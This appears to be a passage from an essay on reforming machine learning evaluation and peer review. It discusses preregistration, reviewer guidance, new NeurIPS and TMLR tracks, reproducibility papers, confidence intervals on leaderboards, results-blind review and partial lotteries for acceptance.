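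Diaz-Rodriguez imagines a reviewer asking for other measures of similarity, and dismisses the request as adding to the authors' workload without making the claim more valid. Trying a second measure would take minutes and could show that the pattern comes from the measure rather than the models, though trying every possible measure would be excessive. Reviewers who stop asking for bigger models will have to be stricter about controls.

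The paper also argues that demands for huge experiments are unfair because they shut out researchers without large budgets, especially in poorer countries. Critics reply that unequal resources are a matter for funders and shouldn't affect what counts as good evidence. But the proposal doesn't depend on fairness, because the test with planted errors is better evidence about the step checker than a win with a model ten times the size would be, whoever runs it. Small experiments mislead when the claim is about large models, and Diaz-Rodriguez accepts that a reviewer can ask for scale in that case.

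### Slow, costly and easy to bend

These methods vary so much in price that a general complaint about cost means little. Running an earlier version of the whole Intelligence Index on GPT-6 Astra cost $3,013.30, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. The biology trial took more than 22,000 paid participant hours. Reading 200 wrong answers takes a few days. It makes sense to start with the cheapest test that could show the claim is wrong, and to save trials for claims that people will act on.

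Slowness is a more serious problem. The biology trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, when better models were already available. They warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst that current models could do. Its findings about the models are already out of date. The finding that beginners struggle to get good answers and to recognise bad ones may last longer, but only another trial could confirm that.

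Tailored experiments are also hard to compare. A study of step checking and a study of mixup share no measure, such as word error rate, that would let anyone rank them. A buyer choosing among ten speech recognisers needs a common test, and Diaz-Rodriguez doesn't propose abolishing such tests. But a ranking doesn't help much in explaining why one recogniser works better than another.

The best objection is that authors who design their own tests can pick flattering ones, perhaps without realising it. Diaz-Rodriguez answers that explicit predictions and negative controls prevent this, but authors choose those too. A stronger safeguard is preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their hypothesis, main measure and analysis plan before seeing the results.

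The biology trial shows what registering a plan can prevent. Hong and colleagues had registered completion of the three core tasks as their main outcome. They also compared the groups on four single tasks, and made each comparison twice, once for all participants and once for those who attended regularly. One of these ten comparisons was statistically significant. Among regular attenders, 80% of those with language models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the others. Without a registered plan, the team could have built its paper around that result. If the models had no effect, ten independent comparisons would still produce at least one significant result at the usual 5% threshold about 40% of the time. These ten overlap, so the true figure is lower. The benefit may well be real, but the registered plan lets readers see that this comparison wasn't the main test.

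Researchers can change their plan as long as they report the change. Hong and colleagues lowered the standard for success in one task after the trial had ended. The people analysing the data didn't yet know who was in which group, so they couldn't have picked the new standard to suit a result.

Hullman and colleagues warn that preregistration can't make a finding reliable if the measurements are too noisy for the size of the effect. The biology trial was properly registered and still too small. Cheating on preregistration is also easier in machine learning than in medicine, because nobody can secretly run an eight-week trial before registering it, but a team can run an experiment overnight, see that it works and register it in the morning.

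Not all research needs a registered plan. Herrmann and colleagues distinguish exploratory work, which looks for ideas, from confirmatory work, which tests an idea already stated. They think most machine learning papers are exploratory but are presented as confirmatory. Adding a significance test doesn't fix this, because it can't correct for a biased choice of datasets or a badly tuned rival method. A team could instead explore freely on half of its questions while a colleague keeps the other half, then register one prediction and ask the colleague to test it on the half held back.

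## Setting rules for reviewers, conferences and leaderboards

Careful controls take weeks and often leave an author with a smaller claim. A rival who skips them can submit sooner and call a narrow lead "state of the art". According to Oh, authors who hedge therefore put themselves at a disadvantage, and conferences don't penalise anyone for claiming more than the evidence supports.

Suppose a conference accepts 25% of submissions, and a bold claim makes a paper 1.5 times as likely to get in as a hedged one (an invented figure). An author's chances then depend on what everybody else does:

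| | Everyone else is bold | Everyone else hedges |
|---|---|---|
| This author is bold | 25% | 37.5% |
| This author hedges | 16.7% | 25% |

In both columns, an author does better by being bold. But if everyone is bold, everyone still has a 25% chance of acceptance, and readers can no longer tell strong results from weak ones by the wording. Authors as a group wouldn't get more papers accepted by agreeing to hedge, so pressure for a rule will probably have to come from readers, funders and organisers. A rule works if it lowers the 1.5 to about 1.

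### Telling reviewers what not to count

ACL-IJCNLP (2021), that year's main conference on language processing, admitted in its advice to reviewers that some had been giving low scores to any system that fell short of the best result. It told them not to reject a paper just for falling short, or accept one just because its results were better. If a paper claims X and performance goes up, reviewers should ask, "is that really because of X?" Authors could cite the advice when answering their reviewers, and area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, could ask them to rewrite a review.

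ACL Rolling Review has kept the rule. It tells reviewers that best scores are "neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution", and that falling short doesn't matter unless the authors claimed to have the best score. It also tells them to ask for a comparison with a company's closed model only if the paper's claim depends on it. Since October 2024 authors have been able to report bad reviews to the area chair. Since May 2025 the worst reviewers can lose the right to submit papers in the next cycle, but the examples given of bad reviewing are very short, rude or machine-written reviews. A reviewer who politely rejects a paper for missing the best score probably risks little more than a complaint.

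It's hard to tell whether any of this changed reviewing. The reviews that Purkayastha and colleagues studied date from 2022, after the advice had gone out, so they can't show a change. Authors may have changed more. Oh found that mentions of the state of the art became much less common in ACL abstracts after 2021, but the same happened in abstracts at CVPR, a computer vision conference that ACL's advice doesn't cover, so something else may explain much of the drop.

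At *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal, the main question for reviewers is whether the evidence supports the paper's claims. Lotfi and colleagues cite it as a venue that judges correctness and significance instead of setting a bar for novelty or benchmark gains. Under such a rule, an author who writes "state of the art" has one more claim to defend and gets little in return, so the 1.5 in the example could even fall below 1. The danger is that authors will claim so little that nobody could object, so reviewers must also judge whether anyone would want to know the result.

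NeurIPS (2026) chose 88 journal papers for presentation at its December conference, and 64 of them came from TMLR. This suggests that authors can publish in TMLR without giving up visibility, but it doesn't show that claims in TMLR papers are more accurate than claims published elsewhere.

### Widening what counts as a contribution

In 2026 NeurIPS renamed its Datasets & Benchmarks Track the Evaluations & Datasets Track. Submissions to the track need not "beat a baseline", and negative results and critical analyses are welcome (NeurIPS, 2026). Authors who submit a dataset must explain which claims it can support and under what assumptions, which is close to the validity argument that Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend.

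The exemption doesn't apply in the main track. In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2026) directs papers there if their main contribution is a new method and the evaluation only supports it, so most contests for the best score fall outside the exemption.

Authors submitting to the main track now choose a contribution type, and NeurIPS (2026) gives reviewers different instructions for each. A theory paper needs no experiments and doesn't have to outperform anything. A "Concept & Feasibility" paper can present an idea too big to validate in one paper. A "Negative Results" paper explains why something doesn't work. One example NeurIPS (2026) gives is a 2016 paper showing that the usual explanations of why trained models perform well on new data couldn't account for neural networks.

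That paper is famous, so an author can't infer much from it about how reviewers would treat an unknown one. Negative results also have to contradict a widely held belief, so an experiment that merely failed isn't enough. Most papers will still go in the "General" category. Reviewers there may ask whether a paper handles a difficult task better than earlier work, but NeurIPS tells them to value new insights and gains in efficiency or fairness too.

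The NeurIPS (2026) call for papers gave 24 September 2026 as the date for decisions on evaluation papers, so it is too early to judge the new scope. The track's earlier history suggests that researchers respond to what a conference will publish. Submissions rose 84% in one year, from 987 in 2023 to 1,820 in 2024, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). By comparison, Oh's figures imply that accepted papers at six large conferences grew by about 24% a year from 2021 to 2025. However, many of the roughly 460 papers the track accepted in 2024 presumably introduced new benchmarks on which researchers could claim a best score.

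### Credit for checking other people's results

NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) introduces the conference's first official track for reproducibility papers, which it describes as an experiment. TMLR has to accept a study first, and a committee then checks that it suits the track. The authors present the study at the conference in Sydney, but unlike evaluation papers, it doesn't appear in the NeurIPS proceedings, so it counts as a TMLR paper rather than a NeurIPS paper.

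The track grew out of a challenge that began in 2018 as a small community project. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) explains that people needed encouragement to take part because the field's usual standards don't reward reproducibility studies, which don't propose new designs or beat the best scores. The organisers gradually added rewards, including journal publication, poster sessions and, in 2025, a dedicated conference. They value a careful failure to reproduce a result as much as a confirmation.

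The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, including a prize-winning critical analysis of min-p sampling, a method for choosing a language model's next word. By comparison, Oh's six conferences accepted roughly 20,600 papers in 2025. Researchers also publish replications elsewhere, but most winning scores will probably never be checked independently.

### Changing what leaderboards publish

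Oh wants leaderboards to show win rates or confidence intervals beside the average score. The bootstrap is a common way to measure the uncertainty. The organisers draw tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, until they have as many as the benchmark contains. They record which model leads on that sample, then repeat the process thousands of times.

In the invented five-task comparison, System A led only because of Task 1. It would lead in every redraw that included Task 1 and trail in the rest. The chance that five draws with replacement all miss Task 1 is (4/5)⁵, or 33%, so A would lead in 67% of redraws. If the leaderboard printed "67%" and "wins 1 task in 5" next to A's average, A's makers would find it much harder to claim that A is better in general.

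The forecasting benchmark FEV-Bench already publishes bootstrap intervals for win rates, which Oh says often show no clear difference between the top models. Chatbot Arena also publishes margins of error, and it was doing so when Meta tested 27 private variants there, so a high rank was apparently still worth considerable effort. Margins help careful readers, but people can easily ignore them when the table still ranks one model first.

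TREC, the series of text search evaluations, tries to make first place worth less by forbidding participants to advertise their results. Chen and colleagues' game suggests why this could help. In the earlier example, second place was worth 4 and first place was worth 10, so the runner-up gained by spending 2 to move up. If a ban on advertising cut the value of first place to 5, the runner-up would spend 2 to gain 1 and would do better to stay in second place.

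The evidence that the ban works is anecdotal. Church and Kordoni say that participants appreciate the principle but find it hard not to boast. They contrast TREC with a 2019 contest in answering questions about written passages. That contest's call for papers stressed interpretability, error analysis and whether skills carry over from one kind of text to another, but its results page opened with a leaderboard and congratulated the winners.

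The same contest had 18 datasets, six each for training, development and testing. Church and Kordoni suggest that the organisers could have repeated it with the datasets split in other ways, to find out when training on one kind of question helps with another. The main result would then have been about transfer, so the ranking of teams would have mattered less.

TREC's ban would be hard to copy on a commercial leaderboard. Companies enter largely for the publicity and might leave without it, and anyone can run a public test themselves and announce the score. A ban would also keep useful information from buyers. A milder rule could let companies advertise their rank only if they gave the margin of error and the number of variants they had tested.

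### Matching the wording to the evidence

The least demanding proposal needs no new experiments. Oh asks authors to write "ranks first on this benchmark" or "achieves lowest average error" when that is all they have shown. Reviewers would check only whether the wording fits the numbers, so authors couldn't claim to "significantly outperform" rivals with a method that loses on many of the tasks. Oh expects readers to start treating "ranks first" as a claim of general superiority too, and so wants authors to report win rates and effect sizes alongside it.

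A conference could go further and adopt a scale, for instance:

| What the authors have shown | What they may write |
|---|---|
| Best average, but behind on most tasks | "Lowest average error on these five tasks" |
| Best average, ahead on most tasks, and too large a lead to be luck | "Better than the baseline on this benchmark" |
| The same on new data, with equal tuning for both systems | "Better than the baseline at this kind of task" |

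Oh draws on two precedents from medicine. CONSORT is a checklist of what researchers must disclose about how they ran a clinical trial. GRADE separates the quality of the evidence from the strength of the recommendation, so a doctor can see when a firm recommendation has weak support. Oh says both improved practice but gives no figures.

Machine learning has had checklists for some years, with mixed results. ACL Rolling Review requires authors to complete one on responsible research, but found that some answered "yes" to every question, including questions that didn't apply to their work. Since December 2024 it has been able to reject papers without review in flagrant cases. A checklist on claims would need similar enforcement, though reviewers can at least check the wording of an abstract against a table in the same paper.

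### Judging the study before the results

In results-blind review, reviewers judge a study's question and method without seeing the results. In the strictest form, they do this before the authors run the study, and the journal commits to publishing it whatever the results. The authors have to register their plan first, but reviewers can help improve it while it is still easy to change.

Choosing studies before anyone knows their results removes a bias that honest reviewing of finished papers can't. Suppose many teams test a trick that adds one point to a system's accuracy, in experiments with a standard error of one point. If journals publish only gains of two points or more, they will publish about 16% of the studies, and the average published gain will be 2.5 points. If they choose the studies before the results are known, the average will be close to the true gain of one point.

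ACL Rolling Review borrows a little of this. It tells reviewers to skim a paper first and ask whether answering its question would advance the field, and adds, "Do NOT look at the results yet." It explains that results seem obvious in hindsight and that people dismiss evidence against what they already believe. But reviewers do see the results before they decide, and nobody can check whether they waited to look.

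The full version suits expensive studies that test a clear prediction, such as the biology trial. It helps less when a team can run its experiment overnight, because the team may already have seen its results and submitted only its wins. Some work is interesting mainly because of how well it turned out. AlexNet's design was mostly old, so reviewers who saw only the plan might well have rejected it.

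### Making room for work that can't win yet

Lotfi and colleagues want to protect ideas that today's benchmarks undervalue. Suppose reviewers give one paper 9 for novelty and 4 for performance, and another paper 7 for both. A conference that ranks papers by their average score would put the second paper ahead, by 7 to 6.5. Lotfi and colleagues would rank papers separately on each quality and accept the top papers from each ranking, so the more novel paper would get in too. They also suggest that strong disagreement between reviewers may be a sign of an important idea. One reviewer of the paper that introduced generative adversarial networks thought it "may not yet be quite strong enough for NIPS."

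They also call for venues with their own standards. Position papers, which argue for a view about what the field should do, already have such venues. NeurIPS (2026) accepts a wider range of methods for them and judges their significance by different criteria. Oh's paper and that of Lotfi and colleagues both appeared as position papers at ICML in 2026. Critics of leaderboards therefore have somewhere to publish, but a researcher whose unusual new kind of network scores badly has fewer places to do so.

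Lotfi and colleagues say less about long-term funding. Their best example in support of it is probably the LSTM, a neural network with a form of memory, which two researchers published in 1997. Their paper gathered citations slowly for a decade while the field preferred other methods, but LSTMs later helped to power widely used voice assistants. A three-year grant that depended on benchmark scores could easily have ended before then.

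But DARPA's early grants were long and had few conditions, and they led to the system of reputation and silence that benchmarks replaced. Lotfi and colleagues answer that protected work must still excel by some standard, such as rigour or conceptual clarity, and that the protection should expire. They support parallel rankings with mathematical models and analogies, not with results from a conference that has tried them.

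### Keeping prestige out

A sceptic could object that all these rules replace a number with somebody's opinion. A negative result has to be surprising, a concept paper has to have the potential to change the field, and both judgements depend on taste. When reviewers are unsure, they may rely on the authors' names, as the WSDM experiment suggests. Scores also tend to favour famous labs, since rich labs win more often and are often the famous ones. But with a score, an unknown team can at least prove its point without anyone's approval.

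Hiding authors' names from reviewers is the obvious safeguard. The NeurIPS (2026) call made it the default for evaluation papers, with exceptions for datasets that authors can't anonymise. But reviewers can still learn who wrote a paper. ACL Rolling Review has allowed authors to post signed copies of their papers online since January 2024, and can only ask reviewers to read a submission before searching for related work. Reviewers may also guess the source of a paper that describes an enormous training run, because only a handful of companies could have done the work.

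Fixing the criteria in advance also helps. NeurIPS doesn't let anyone change a paper's contribution type after submission, so a reviewer can't accept one theory paper for its proofs and mark down another for its lack of experiments. Conferences can also require reviewers to give reasons that others can check. ACL Rolling Review requires a reviewer who calls a paper unoriginal to name the earlier work. Neither rule does much about a reviewer who just doesn't find a result surprising.

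Lotfi and colleagues suggest a partial lottery, in which organisers draw at random among papers of similar quality. This can spread the advantage of a famous name over more papers without reducing the total. Suppose a conference has 1,000 submissions and 250 places, and a famous name moves a paper up 30 places in the ranking. With an ordinary cut-off, the name gets a paper in if it deserved to rank between 251st and 280th. If the conference instead accepts the top 100 and draws the other 150 from the next 300, the name raises a paper's chance from 50% to 100% if it deserved to rank between 101st and 130th, and from zero to 50% if it deserved to rank between 401st and 430th. Twice as many papers benefit, each by half as much, so the total advantage is the same.

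A lottery would stop reviewers from using reputation to break ties. It can't remove favouritism already in their ratings, so it has to be combined with anonymous review.

Whether the evidence supports the claim, a criterion TMLR and Oh share, is probably the safest of the new criteria. Reviewers can disagree about that too, but they can settle many of these disagreements by pointing to a table, a missing control or a sentence in the abstract. An unknown author can answer an objection about evidence with another experiment, but can't do much about a reviewer who says the idea isn't exciting.
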